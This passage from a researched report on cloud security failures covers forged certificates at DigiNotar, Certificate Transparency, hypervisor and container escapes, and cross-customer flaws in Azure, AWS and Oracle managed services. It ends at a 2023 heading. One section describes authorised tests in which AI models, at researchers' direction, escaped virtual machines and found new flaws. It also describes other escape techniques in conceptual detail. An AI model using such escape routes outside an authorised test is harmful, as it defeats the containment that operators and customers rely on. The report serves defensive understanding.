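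Fox-IT identified 531 forged certificates, for sites including those of Facebook, Skype, Twitter, the CIA, Mossad and MI6. There may have been more. The logs could not rule this out, because DigiNotar kept them on the servers that the intruder controlled and Fox-IT found signs of tampering.

Most of the known damage came from one forged certificate, valid for all of Google's sites. In August someone diverted Iranian users trying to reach Google, probably by feeding false addresses to the directory servers that browsers use to find sites. With the forged certificate, an impostor could pass as Gmail, read messages and collect passwords. Many browsers check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid, and from these queries Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues call this a very rough guide to the number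 of people, since several users can share an address and some older browsers don't make the check.

### Forty-one days

DigiNotar's automatic check of the certificates it had issued against its office records had stopped working. When staff restored the check on July 19, they found 128 forged certificates. DigiNotar revoked them and found more over the following days. It hired a security firm, and by the end of July it believed it had contained the intrusion. It did not tell the public, even after it learned on July 28 that someone in Iran was checking whether one of the forged certificates still worked. DigiNotar had missed the forged Google certificate, and heavy use of it began on August 4.

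On August 28 a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google help forum that Chrome had blocked the site. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Other browsers had no such list, and Chrome had none for most other websites. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on August 29, after the German and Dutch governments' computer emergency teams had passed on the warning. It had known of the breach for 41 days. An announcement in July would have let browser makers remove DigiNotar before the mass interception started.

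### Why DigiNotar failed and RSA survived

On September 3 the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar. Most browser makers that still trusted the company then did the same, which made its certificates useless to websites. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20.

RSA's parent company, EMC, spent $66 million on new fobs and on monitoring customers' transactions, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That was about 0.3 percent of the revenue EMC (2011) expected for the year. RSA's revenue grew 13 percent in the quarter after the breach, and a year later EMC was releasing part of the money set aside for the breach because it had not all been needed, according to figures in StorageNewsletter's *EMC* (2012). SecurID made up only a little over half of RSA's business, so the growth does not show that SecurID customers were content. But there is no sign that they left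 in large numbers.

RSA may have been too central to punish. Replacing SecurID would have meant new hardware for every employee and new login servers, in the middle of an emergency. A website could replace a DigiNotar certificate with a rival's fairly quickly. DigiNotar also received some leniency where it was hard to replace. The certificates it had issued for Dutch government services stayed valid until September 28, and the tax administration kept using some of its certificates even after that. Fox-IT never examined two systems because the tax and customs service could not do without them.

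But RSA also disclosed its breach within a day of confirming it, while DigiNotar kept quiet for six weeks. RSA could repair the damage with new seeds. DigiNotar could not list all the certificates that the intruder had created, so browser makers had no reliable way to reject only the forgeries. Comodo, a much larger certificate authority, had suffered a breach in March 2011 in which the intruder left the same signature. It promptly revoked nine forged certificates and alerted the browser makers, who continued to trust it, perhaps because of its candour or its size.

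A later case helps to separate the two. In 2017, after years of improperly issued certificates, the main browser makers decided to stop trusting Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. They phased out its certificates over more than a year to give websites time to switch, and Symantec sold the business. Symantec's size made its removal from the list of trusted authorities slower and less disruptive, but did not prevent it.

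Browser makers could do this because a few companies decide for almost everyone which authorities to trust. Nobody had that power over RSA, so each customer had to decide alone whether to leave, and had to pay the full cost if it did. A hyperscaler's customers are in the same position, but they have far more to move than a set of login tokens. The threat of sudden ruin, which ought to keep a certificate authority careful, therefore does little to keep a cloud provider careful.

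### Certificate Transparency

The DigiNotar case strengthened the argument for a system that would expose forged certificates without relying on the authority that issued them. In 2013 three Google engineers, Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, published the specification for Certificate Transparency, a set of public certificate logs that anyone can search.

Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends its contents to several logs run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed receipt that commits it to publishing the entry, usually within a day, and the authority attaches the receipts to the certificate. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack receipts, and the other main browsers later adopted similar rules. Because the receipts come with the certificate, a government that controls the network cannot defeat the check by blocking access to the logs.

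The logs' own operators might also cheat, so the design makes it hard to alter a log unnoticed. The log computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each certificate. It then hashes these hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single hash remains, which the log signs and publishes. Changing or deleting any entry would change that final hash. The operator can prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries with only about 30 hashes, because halving a billion 30 times leaves roughly one.

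Under this system, modern browsers would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's forged Google certificate unless it came with receipts, and getting receipts would have put it in public logs by about July 11, seven weeks before the Gmail user's warning. In 2015 Google used the logs to discover that a Symantec subsidiary had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec said the certificate was for an internal test.

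The logs do not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and they help only if someone checks them. Fina, a Croatian authority that Windows trusted but the other main browser makers did not, issued 12 certificates for an address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare, which runs a log-monitoring service, did not notice until September 2025. An attacker can do a lot of harm in the hours before the owner sees an entry and gets the certificate revoked. If someone steals the private key of a genuine certificate, no new entry appears.

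### Cloud logins have no public log

No large cloud provider publishes a comparable log of the tokens its identity system issues, and there are practical reasons for this. A certificate is a public document that lasts for weeks or months, while a token may last an hour and records who logged in to what. Providers also issue vastly more tokens than certificate authorities issue certificates. Logging hashes instead of tokens could hide the personal details, but the log would still be enormous.

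The larger obstacle is that nobody outside the provider can insist on one. A browser can reject a certificate that has no receipts because the browser's maker is independent of the certificate authority. In a cloud login, the provider both issues the token and checks it. Google's internal record of its tokens could expose a forgery that has no matching entry, but customers have to trust that Google checks it. Providers publish the public keys that match their signing keys, so customers can see which keys are in use, but not what anyone has signed with them.

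Customers can do a little checking themselves. An intruder with a forged token skips the login page, so there can be a record of someone reading mail but none of that person logging in. A customer that compares the two sets of records might catch the forgery, but only if the provider keeps both, shares them, and has not let the intruder alter them.

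## 2009 to 2026: escapes from virtual machines and containers

An attacker who cannot forge a login can try to reach a cloud customer's data by renting a virtual machine or container on shared hardware and breaking out of it. Researchers have demonstrated each step on live clouds, and in 2026 they began using AI systems to help find the flaws. Nobody has publicly reported a criminal or spy using this attack against a hyperscaler's customers.

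### Why a virtual machine is harder to escape

Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so they usually expose much more code to an attacker than virtual machines do. Linux offers programs more than 300 functions for tasks such as opening a file or sending data, and millions of lines of code implement them. A serious mistake in any function that a container may call can give an attacker control of the host. An attacker who takes over a virtual machine's own operating system gains only the machine they already rented. To reach the host, they need a mistake in the hypervisor or in the host software that handles the machine's disk and network traffic.

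Cloud providers often put each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine, so that a malicious customer who breaks out of a container reaches only their own data. An attacker who escapes from the virtual machine can expose the memory of every customer on the computer, including passwords and encryption keys.

### Landing next to a victim

The attacker first has to get onto the victim's computer. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) tested how hard this was on EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's internal network addresses followed a pattern, so the researchers could use a target's address to estimate its location and machine size. They launched machines of the same size in the same zone, then traced network routes to check whether any were on the target's computer.

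Over 18 days of brute force, 1,785 machines started by the researchers shared a computer with only 141 of 1,686 public web servers, or 8.4 percent. But EC2 tended to put new machines on the same few computers, so an attacker did much better by waiting for the victim to start a machine. When the researchers started a victim machine of their own and launched 20 more within about five minutes, at least one of the 20 shared the victim's computer in 12 of 30 attempts, at a cost of a few dollars. An attacker might not have to wait, because many websites start extra machines automatically when traffic rises, and anyone can send them traffic.

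AWS later separated its customers' internal networks, which broke these techniques. In 2015, Varadarajan and colleagues described a new test that used an awkward memory operation to slow down every virtual machine on the same computer. On EC2 it raised a test website's average response time from 4.7 to 10.6 milliseconds, so an attacker could confirm from outside that they had found the right computer. When the researchers launched ten attacking machines together with ten victims on Azure, at least one attacker shared a computer with a victim almost every time, compared with 10 percent for random placement among 1,000 computers. On EC2, 20 attacking machines launched five minutes after 20 victims succeeded 88 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random placement. Each run cost between 14 cents and about $8.

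Those rates are for reaching any one of a group of victims, so an attacker who wanted one particular machine would have succeeded less often. But the cost was so low that a serious attacker would be deterred only if providers had since made placement hundreds of times harder.

### Memory bugs in the hypervisor

In September 2014 AWS restarted up to a tenth of its EC2 machines within a few days to fix a flaw in Xen, the hypervisor it then used, before the details became public on October 1. The flaw let a virtual machine read past the end of a small area of memory, which could expose data belonging to Xen or to another customer.

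A far more powerful flaw became public in November 2026. It was in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and AWS and Google base their own hypervisors on KVM. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) describes how researchers at Terra Security rented a virtual machine from DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider, and read about 127 GB of the host computer's memory.

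KVM confines each virtual machine with a table that translates the machine's memory addresses into locations in the computer's real memory. Some providers let customers run a second virtual machine inside the first. When a certain reset signal stopped the inner machine, KVM failed to switch the processor back to the outer machine's table, so the processor kept using memory that the system had already released. Once the system reused that memory, an attacker could fill it with a forged table pointing to any location in the computer's real memory.

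A security fix from 2022 had introduced the mistake. It affected only computers with AMD processors whose owners allowed these nested machines, and many of the providers that the researchers surveyed did not. DigitalOcean patched its computers, and its customers did not have to do anything. The Hacker News found neither reports of attackers using the flaw nor guidance on how to detect past attempts, so DigitalOcean customers have no obvious way to check for them. Krčmář reports in *Januscape* another recent KVM escape, discovered by Hyunwoo Kim, that works on both Intel and AMD processors.

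### A processor flaw that came back

A processor flaw can leak data between virtual machines even if the hypervisor has no bugs. To save time, processors start on work before checking whether it is allowed, then discard the result if it isn't. The discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data, and a program can work out what the data was by timing its own memory requests. In August 2018 Intel disclosed L1 Terminal Fault, or L1TF, a flaw that let a virtual machine read any data in the cache of the processor core it was using, including data belonging to other customers.

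Within two days, AWS announced in *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* (2018) that it had protected all its EC2 hosts. A complete software fix would have badly slowed older processors, so AWS and Google instead cleared the cache at certain points before a customer's virtual machine ran, and stopped different customers from using the same core at once. This kept other customers' data out of the cache, but a virtual machine could still read anything that got in.

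In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues ran two tasks on one core from inside a virtual machine. The first sent the hypervisor requests that made the processor briefly load a chosen piece of the host's memory into the cache, and the second used L1TF to read it. They used this method to search the host's memory for other virtual machines, found a web server running in one, and copied the private key that proves the website's identity.

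They did this in 2025 on live Google and AWS servers, with both companies' permission. They rented whole servers so that only their own machines were at risk, and both companies confirmed that their shared servers used the same hardware and software. On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 attempts recovered the complete key, in 14.2 hours on average. The attack read only about one byte a second and got roughly half the bytes wrong, but the program checked its results as it went. For example, the key was built from two prime numbers, and a misread number would almost certainly not be prime. All ten attempts made during heavy activity from other machines on the server succeeded.

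On AWS, the same attack revealed the existence of other virtual machines but none of the data inside them. AWS keeps customers' memory out of the range of addresses that its hypervisor can normally reach, so the attack could not make the hypervisor load it. In *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, AWS engineer Saidi told customers their data was "not at risk". That is probably right, though the researchers did not check every place where customer data might be. In their *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues, 2025), they urged Amazon to publish the details of this defence because its security "hinges" on them.

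Google paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud bug bounty had ever given, and separated memory in a similar way on the affected computers. Google had tried in 2020 to rid KVM of all code of the kind the attack exploited, but it missed this piece. Neither company's monitoring detected the attacks over several months, although Google had been watching for some types of L1TF attack since 2018. The researchers did not test Azure or Oracle, so customers cannot tell how those clouds would have done.

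### Container escapes and shared GPUs

Many servers use a program called runC to start containers. A flaw disclosed in 2019 let a malicious container overwrite the host's copy of runC. The next time the host used runC, it ran the attacker's code with full administrative privileges.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit had flaws with similar results. The toolkit gives containers access to GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, and needs high privileges on the host to do so. In September 2024 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw that let a specially built container reach the host's files. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and it released another in early 2025. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed a second flaw, which an attacker could exploit with a three-line container build file.

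These flaws matter most for AI services where customers upload their own containers and several customers share a GPU server. If only containers separate them, one malicious customer could copy the others' models and data. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine should confine the attacker to their own.

### Azurescape

In 2021 researchers showed how an attacker could get around that second barrier without breaking it. Microsoft's Azure Container Instances service runs customers' containers, and it kept some of them in clusters, groups of virtual machines managed by the open-source software Kubernetes. *Finding Azurescape*, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a cluster with about 120 virtual machines and 100 customer containers. Each customer had its own virtual machine, and a firewall blocked traffic between them. A central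 program, the API server, controlled all the virtual machines.

The researchers uploaded a container that could identify the copy of runC that had started it. Microsoft was using a version from October 2016, which had the flaw disclosed in 2019. The researchers used that flaw to break out of their container and take control of the virtual machine it ran on. Microsoft had designed the service to tolerate such an escape, and the machine held nothing belonging to other customers.

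They next tried a known flaw in Kubernetes, since the clusters also ran old versions of it, from 2017 and 2018. The attack failed because Microsoft had moved the vulnerable function into a separate program, called the bridge, and had fixed the flaw there. While working out why, they noticed a more promising weakness in how the bridge handled customers' requests to run commands in their containers. It passed each request to the customer's virtual machine with a token that proved the bridge's identity, although the virtual machine accepted requests without one.

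That token let its holder run commands in any container in the cluster, including the one that held the API server. An attacker only had to break out of their own container, ask Azure to run a command in it, and capture the token when it arrived. They could then take over the API server and, through it, every customer's container in the cluster.

Microsoft stopped the bridge from sending the token, but the researchers found a second way in, which Microsoft also fixed. Each virtual machine reported its own network address, and the bridge used this report to decide where to send commands. It did not check that the report was an address. The researchers reported carefully written text instead, which made the bridge send their command to the API server.

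Microsoft said in *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerability in Azure Container Instances service* (2021) that it had found no unauthorised access to customer data. It notified customers whose containers had been on the same clusters as the researchers', and advised them to replace any powerful credentials they had given the service before August 31, 2021. It told all other customers that they did not need to act. That advice was only as reliable as Microsoft's investigation, and Microsoft did not say in the statement what period it had investigated. The service had been open since 2017, and attackers could have known about the runC flaw since 2019. Unit 42 was more cautious and recommended that all customers replace such credentials and check their logs.

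Microsoft also failed to replace every old copy of runC. *Azure Container Instances Escape* (2022) describes how another group used the same flaw, which still worked under certain conditions, to break out of its container in November 2021. This group could not reach other customers, and Microsoft fixed the problem in January 2022.

The virtual machines in Azurescape worked as intended. The attack succeeded because Microsoft ran software with a flaw that had been public for two years, and because its control plane sent a powerful token to a machine that a customer might have taken over. Running the flawed software was careless, but sending the token was worse because it turned an escape that Microsoft had planned for into control over about a hundred customers' containers.

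### How the providers have hardened their systems

AWS made its hypervisor smaller with the Nitro System, launched in 2017, which moves disk and network handling from the server to separate cards. AWS says the remaining hypervisor is lightweight and manages memory and processor time. It also says the design gives its own administrators no way to log in to the servers.

On its newest Graviton5 machines, AWS has gone further and proved mathematically that the part of the hypervisor that separates customers does what it should. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, for every possible sequence of events. Tests cover only the cases someone thought to try. The proofs would rule out many memory bugs, but they assume that the hardware works correctly, so they would not cover a hardware fault like L1TF.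 AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs.

Google developed gVisor, which puts a substitute for most of the operating system between a container and its host. The container's requests go to gVisor, and only a limited set of simpler ones reaches the real system. Google also pays outsiders to attack KVM. Its kvmCTF programme opened in 2024 with a reward of $250,000 for a full escape from a virtual machine. Microsoft has offered the same amount for serious flaws in its hypervisor, Hyper-V. Its Azure Boost system moves storage and network work to separate hardware, much as Nitro does.

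These measures are sensible, but most of the evidence that they work comes from the companies that built them. The L1TF study is more useful because outsiders ran the same attack against two providers. AWS's extra layer protected its customers' data from an attack that nobody had planned for, while Google's defences only slowed it.

### Escapes found with AI

Attackers can now search for flaws in these defences much faster. In August 2026, Dinaburg told OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber model to escape from a virtual machine on his own computer (*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, 2026). It escaped three times, at first by using recently published flaws in his operating system. After he installed all available updates, it used public flaws whose fixes had not yet reached his version of Linux. He then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, and the model found several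 flaws that nobody had reported. It worked for hours with little guidance, and Dinaburg mainly had to restart the computer when it froze.

His virtual machine ran on QEMU, a much larger program than the ones AWS uses, so the result does not show that the model could escape from a hyperscaler's machines. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) notes that Firecracker, the small alternative that AWS wrote for Lambda, contained the agents somewhat better but still had weaknesses.

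In a harder test the same month, the software company Vercel offered up to $1 million in prizes to anyone who could break out of its Sandbox service. Sandbox runs customers' code in Firecracker virtual machines on whole servers rented from AWS, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). Yibelo's *PwnEscape* describes how a team found the central flaw within three days. People directed the work, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the source code analysis.

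The flaw was in how the host's Linux system handled network traffic, not in Firecracker or KVM. Linux often waits before calculating a packet's checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors, and records where to write it. A virtual machine could influence that record, so the host would inspect and approve a packet, then write the checksum over part of what it had approved. At first this leaked only 32 bytes of the host's memory, but the team developed it into a full escape on its own test systems. Vercel warned other affected providers, and Linux had a patch by October 19 (Cimpanu, 2026, *Linux patches PwnEscape KVM vulnerability*).

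Firecracker's small size did not help here because the host around it was still large, which is why Yibelo's team chose its target. AWS's own services may not have been exposed, since AWS controls its hosts more tightly than a customer renting servers can. But a provider that counts only the lines of code in its hypervisor will underestimate what an attacker can reach.

AI also makes slow patching more dangerous. Two of Dinaburg's three escapes relied on flaws that were already public. AI agents are well suited to the tedious work of finding which of thousands of known flaws still works on a given system. A service that ran five-year-old software, as Azure Container Instances did in 2021, would be a much easier target today.

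### Have attackers used an escape?

No real attacker is publicly known to have used an escape against a hyperscaler's customers. Palo Alto Networks' *What You Need to Know About Azurescape* reported no known attacks, as did Microsoft. Attackers do use escapes elsewhere. Many companies run VMware's virtual machine software on their own servers. In March 2025 VMware's owner, Broadcom, said it had information suggesting that attackers had exploited three flaws that together allow an escape.

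The lack of reported attacks is more reassuring for memory bugs than for processor leaks. Attempts to exploit a memory bug often crash the host, as Dinaburg found, and a provider would probably investigate a series of unexplained crashes. A careful attacker could practise on their own hardware first, but frequent attacks of this kind would be hard to hide. Exploiting a processor leak causes no crash and leaves almost no trace in ordinary logs. Months of L1TF attacks set off no alarms at Google or AWS, so the lack of reports is very weak evidence that nobody else has tried one.

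I still think such attacks have been rare, mainly because attackers have had easier options. The Capital One thief needed only a badly configured firewall. But that reason applies less to an extremely valuable asset whose owner has closed off the easy routes. That owner can rent whole physical servers to avoid sharing them with attackers. This would have blocked the attack on Google's shared machines, but not Azurescape, which didn't require the attacker to share a computer with the victim.

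## 2021 and 2022: managed services that exposed other customers' data

The Azurescape researchers reached other customers' containers through the software that managed them, without breaking a hypervisor. In 2021 and 2022 researchers found similar flaws in several managed services. The most serious, ChaosDB, gave them the keys to the databases of several thousand Microsoft customers, some of whom had never used the faulty feature.

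### Why managed services were the weak point

When a customer rents a plain virtual machine, the provider expects the customer's software to be hostile. In a managed service, the provider installs the software, so its engineers can easily come to treat the machine as their own. They often connect it to the provider's internal network and give it credentials for jobs such as copying databases or fetching data. But the customer still decides much of what the machine does. A database runs customers' queries, and most databases can also run ordinary programs. A customer who finds a way to use that ability can take over the machine and any credentials on it.

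Wiz, the cloud security company that found ChaosDB, chose its next target by looking for popular services that held sensitive data and gave each customer a machine inside the provider's network. It also expected weaker defences in services that weren't designed to run customers' own code, because the engineers had probably not planned for customers running it by exploiting a flaw.

### ChaosDB

Cosmos DB is one of Azure's main databases, and many very large companies use it. An application opens a Cosmos DB database with its primary key, a long-lived password that lets the holder read, change or delete everything in it. In 2019 Microsoft added Jupyter Notebook, a tool for writing short programs that analyse and chart data, and in February 2021 it began turning the tool on by default in new accounts.

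Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* describes how two of its researchers, Nir Ohfeld and Sagi Tzadik, got from a notebook to other customers' keys in August 2021:

1. They opened a notebook on their own database. It ran in a container, where most code had few privileges. For some reason, code in the programming language C# ran with full administrative privileges.
2. Firewall rules stopped the container from reaching certain internal addresses. Microsoft had set these rules inside the container, so the researchers, now its administrators, deleted them with one short command.
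3. One of the blocked addresses belonged to WireServer, an Azure service that supplies virtual machines with settings and secrets. The researchers asked it for the certificates of the machine that hosted their container. They expected a single pair of keys and received 25 certificates with their private keys.
4. With one certificate they logged in to the system that managed the region's notebook containers. It listed more than 500 Cosmos DB instances, most of them other customers', with an encrypted copy of each primary key.
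5. With another of the 25 certificates they decrypted the primary keys.

An attacker with a customer's primary key could open that customer's database over the internet without using the notebook again. The certificate from the fourth step also worked on management systems in other regions, some of which accepted connections from the internet. A mistake in one notebook container therefore put customers around the world at risk.

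Wiz reported the flaw on August 12, and Microsoft switched the notebooks off within 48 hours. Wiz said it had rarely seen a security team move so fast. But anyone who had already copied a key could still use it. Microsoft could not change the keys itself, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2021), presumably because customers' applications would have stopped working. On August 26, it emailed thousands of customers and told them to create new keys.

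Wiz's *ChaosDB* reports that over 30 percent of Cosmos DB customers received the warning. Wiz counted more than 3,300 exposed customers, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Dissent (2021) in *Microsoft Cloud Databases Vulnerable for Years, Firm Says*. Each had to generate a new primary key and update every application that used the old one. NetSec.news' *CISA* reported that Microsoft said the flaw had not exposed the secondary keys. Customers could therefore keep their applications running on those keys during the change.

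Microsoft warned only the customers whose keys were exposed during Wiz's research, which lasted about a week. Wiz believed attackers could have used the flaw for months, possibly years. It urged everyone who had used the notebook, or had opened an account since January 2021, to replace their keys. If a new customer did not use the notebook for three days, it switched off automatically, but an attacker could have copied the key before then and kept using it.

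Microsoft said in its *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) that its investigation indicated nobody had accessed customer data through the flaw. It told customers by email that it had "no indication" that anyone except Wiz had obtained the keys. That may well be true, but a thief using a stolen primary key looks much like the customer's own application. Wiz gave the better advice, because replacing a key takes some work, but a company could lose its entire database if a theft goes unnoticed.

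The notebooks later returned in a safer form, in temporary workspaces that Azure deleted after an hour. Researchers found another flaw in them in 2022, but to exploit it an attacker would have had to guess a random 128-bit number while a session was still open, and such a number has more possible values than anyone could try. Microsoft fixed the flaw two days after the report, searched its logs for the whole period the flaw had existed, and found no sign of anyone guessing (Microsoft, 2022).

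### ExtraReplica

Wiz's next target was Azure's managed version of PostgreSQL, an open-source database. Microsoft had modified PostgreSQL, and a bug in its changes let a customer take full control of their own database and run commands in its container. From there Wiz could connect to other customers' databases over Azure's internal network, even if their owners had set the firewall to refuse all connections.

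Wiz still needed a way to log in. Each database had a special account that Azure used to copy its contents to a spare server, in case the first one failed. This account logged in with a certificate instead of a password. The database checked that a recognised certificate authority had signed the certificate and that the name on it matched a pattern. But the pattern ended in a wildcard, so it accepted any name that started correctly. Wiz bought a certificate for the expected name with ".wiz-research.com" added to the end. The certificate authority did nothing wrong by selling it, because Wiz owned that address.

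The expected name included an identifier unique to each database, which Wiz could find in the public Certificate Transparency logs. Wiz could then copy the entire database, and proved this on a second account of its own.

Wiz reported the flaws on January 11, 2022. In *Azure Database for PostgreSQL Flexible Server Privilege Escalation and Remote Code Execution* (2022), Microsoft said it had closed the route between customers by January 13 and finished updating all servers by February 25. Customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft also said its analysis had found no access to customer data, but it did not describe the analysis or tell Wiz how many customers had been vulnerable. The flaws affected every database with the public network option, which was the default.

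### SynLapse

Microsoft fixed ChaosDB and the worst part of ExtraReplica within two days, but took more than three months to fix SynLapse, a flaw in Azure Synapse. Synapse gathers data for analysis from a customer's other systems, including those in rival clouds. Machines called integration runtimes fetch the data, using passwords the customer has stored in Synapse. By default, many customers shared a pool of these machines.

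Tzah Pahima of Orca Security, another cloud security company, found that a third-party program for connecting to an Amazon database would run any command hidden in its settings. Synapse's website blocked customers from using that type of connection on the shared machines. Pahima (2022) explains in *SynLapse* that he got around the restriction by editing the web request to replace the name of his own machine with that of the shared pool.

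His commands then ran with the highest Windows privileges. He found several companies' passwords and tokens in readable form in the machine's memory. He also found a certificate for the internal server that managed all the integration runtimes. Anyone with this certificate and the name of a customer's Synapse workspace could act as that workspace, read its stored passwords, and run code on its machines. Pahima considered the certificate the main flaw, since a shared machine that only fetches data doesn't need so much access.

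Orca reported all this on January 4, 2022, and suggested limiting what the certificate could do and giving each customer a separate temporary machine. Microsoft first tried to block the faulty connection type by name. On March 30 Pahima got around the block by labelling the same request as a Microsoft Access connection. Microsoft blocked that label and similar ones on April 10, but missed one, and Pahima got in again. The third patch, released on April 15, worked, 101 days after Orca's report.

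The certificate had kept working for most of that time. On April 4 Orca reminded Microsoft that it could still log in to the management server, and Microsoft revoked the certificate on April 10, 96 days after the report. Microsoft's *Vulnerability mitigated in the third-party Data Connector used in Azure Synapse pipelines* (2022) gives a somewhat different timeline, with the first patch complete by March 2. Microsoft also said it had "closely monitored" the certificate for misuse before revoking it. Monitoring might have detected misuse, but it was a poor reason to leave such a powerful credential working for three months. By early June Microsoft had adopted Orca's suggestions, using temporary machines and tokens with much more limited access.

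Orca noted in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security Advisory Insufficient Tenant Separation in Azure Synapse Service* that providers had taken only days to fix the vulnerabilities it reported earlier. One of these, AutoWarp, was also in Azure, so Microsoft could act quickly when the repair was simple. The Synapse flaw, SynLapse, needed a redesign, but Microsoft spent months patching the entry point instead.

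Microsoft said that its detailed investigation had found no activity except Orca's, and that it had notified affected customers on March 11. It did not say how far back it had looked.

### Superglue

AWS Glue does a similar job to Synapse's integration runtimes, collecting data from a customer's databases and files and converting it for analysis. To give Glue access, a customer creates a role, which is a set of permissions that the service can use inside the customer's account.

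Another Orca researcher, Yanir Tsarimi, found a Glue feature that exposed credentials for the AWS account that ran the service. According to Orca Security's *AWS Glue vulnerability*, a misconfigured internal system then let Orca raise these credentials to full administrative control over Glue in that region. An attacker with that control could assume any role that a customer had created for Glue and read any data the role could access. Pahima told The Stack that even customers who had used Glue only once were at risk unless they had since deleted the role. Orca confirmed the attack using only its own accounts.

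AWS reproduced the attack within hours and had a partial fix in place worldwide by the next morning. It completed the fix in all regions within six days, according to The Stack's *AWS Glue vulnerability let security researchers take over the cloud service*. Customers did not need to take any action.

AWS then gave an unusually strong assurance. It said it had analysed logs "going back to the launch of the service" and had "conclusively determined" that the only related activity was between accounts the researcher owned. According to The Stack, those logs covered more than 50 months.

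AWS's statement covers the whole period in which anyone could have exploited the flaw, whereas Microsoft gave no period for ExtraReplica or SynLapse. It also implies that AWS had kept more than four years of records detailed enough to distinguish an attacker's actions from Glue's normal work. A company that had deleted its old logs could honestly say only that it had found no evidence of an attack. If an attack later came to light, it would clearly contradict what AWS said.

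Customers could also check part of the claim. AWS pointed out that its logging service, CloudTrail, records what Glue does in each customer's account, in logs the customer controls. A customer whose logs showed Glue reading files outside any job the customer had ordered would have had reason to doubt AWS.

In practice the check was difficult. CloudTrail shows only the last 90 days unless a customer has chosen to save more, and AWS disclosed the flaw in January 2022, about four months after Orca found it. An attacker's requests would also have appeared under Glue's name, among its many legitimate requests. AWS did not publish its method, let an outsider repeat the search, or say whether someone with full control of Glue could have altered the logs. AWS had stated exactly what it was claiming, but customers still had to trust it for most of that claim.

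In November 2022, after Datadog found a way to act as the AppSync service in other customers' accounts, AWS (2022) gave the same assurance, again based on logs going back to the service's launch. AWS was less specific about a CloudFormation flaw that became public on the same day as Superglue. It referred to "extensive log analysis" and said that the credentials the researchers obtained gave no access to customer data (AWS, 2022). Microsoft's log search after the second notebook flaw also covered the full period of exposure, but that period was less than two months, so Microsoft needed much less log history.

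### AttachMe and Google's Cloud SQL

In June 2022, Wiz's engineers were connecting their product to Oracle's cloud when they noticed they could attach almost any storage volume to their virtual machine. A volume is a virtual disk that may hold a company's files or the operating system of one of its machines. Oracle's rules required the owner's permission, but the system did not check for it, even when the volume belonged to another customer.

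According to Wiz's *AttachMe*, an attacker needed the volume's identifier and a machine in the same group of data centres, and the volume had to be unattached or set up for sharing. These conditions were fairly easy to meet. Customers did not treat identifiers as secret, and Wiz found many with a simple web search. Unattached volumes were common because Oracle by default kept a machine's disk after the customer deleted the machine. An attacker could also change the files on a disk to take over the next machine that started from it.

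Wiz reported the flaw on June 9 and Oracle fixed it the next day, again without customers having to do anything. CRN's *‘Severe’ Oracle Cloud Infrastructure Vulnerability Found, Fixed* reported that the fix came before attackers could exploit the flaw. Wiz's write-up mentions no search of Oracle's logs that would support this, and the victim would not have noticed an attack, because the attachment would have been recorded in the attacker's account. Oracle made the fastest complete repair of these five cases, but its case has the weakest public evidence that nobody exploited the flaw before the fix.

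In 2022, Wiz also described a milder problem in Cloud SQL, Google's managed database service. Like Microsoft, Google had modified PostgreSQL to give customers some administrative powers without full control. A mistake in the changes let Wiz take full control of its own database and run commands on the system underneath. The first step was much the same as in ExtraReplica, but here Wiz did not show a way to reach other customers' data. One case does not show that Google separated its customers better in general.

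### The recurring mistake

Software as complicated as a database will always have bugs that let some customer run forbidden commands. In ChaosDB, SynLapse and Superglue, such a bug endangered other customers because the attacker then found a credential that worked for many customers. In ChaosDB, a notebook container needed access to one customer's data, but Wiz could obtain certificates from inside it that opened hundreds of databases. Synapse's shared machines had a certificate that controlled the whole service. Glue's internal credentials worked for every customer in a region. Azurescape depended on the same mistake, a token that worked on every container in the cluster.

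Network barriers could have limited the damage, but in ChaosDB Microsoft had put the firewall inside the container it was supposed to confine. Wiz recommended enforcing firewall rules from outside the container, so that an attacker who controls it cannot delete them. In ExtraReplica, the customer's firewall did not cover Azure's internal network, so a customer could block every connection and still be exposed to an attack from another customer. AttachMe was an exception because it required neither a stolen credential nor a container breakout. Oracle had left out a permission check.

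Microsoft's eventual repair of Synapse is a good model for other services. Even if someone breaks into the machine, they find only one customer's data and a token with few powers. Providers have to build in this protection, and customers can do only a little to make up for its absence. Those who chose private networking for their PostgreSQL databases were safe from ExtraReplica. Synapse customers could pay for their own container, but this did not protect them from SynLapse, because the management server that Pahima could reach controlled those containers too.

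## 2023: the stolen Microsoft signing key

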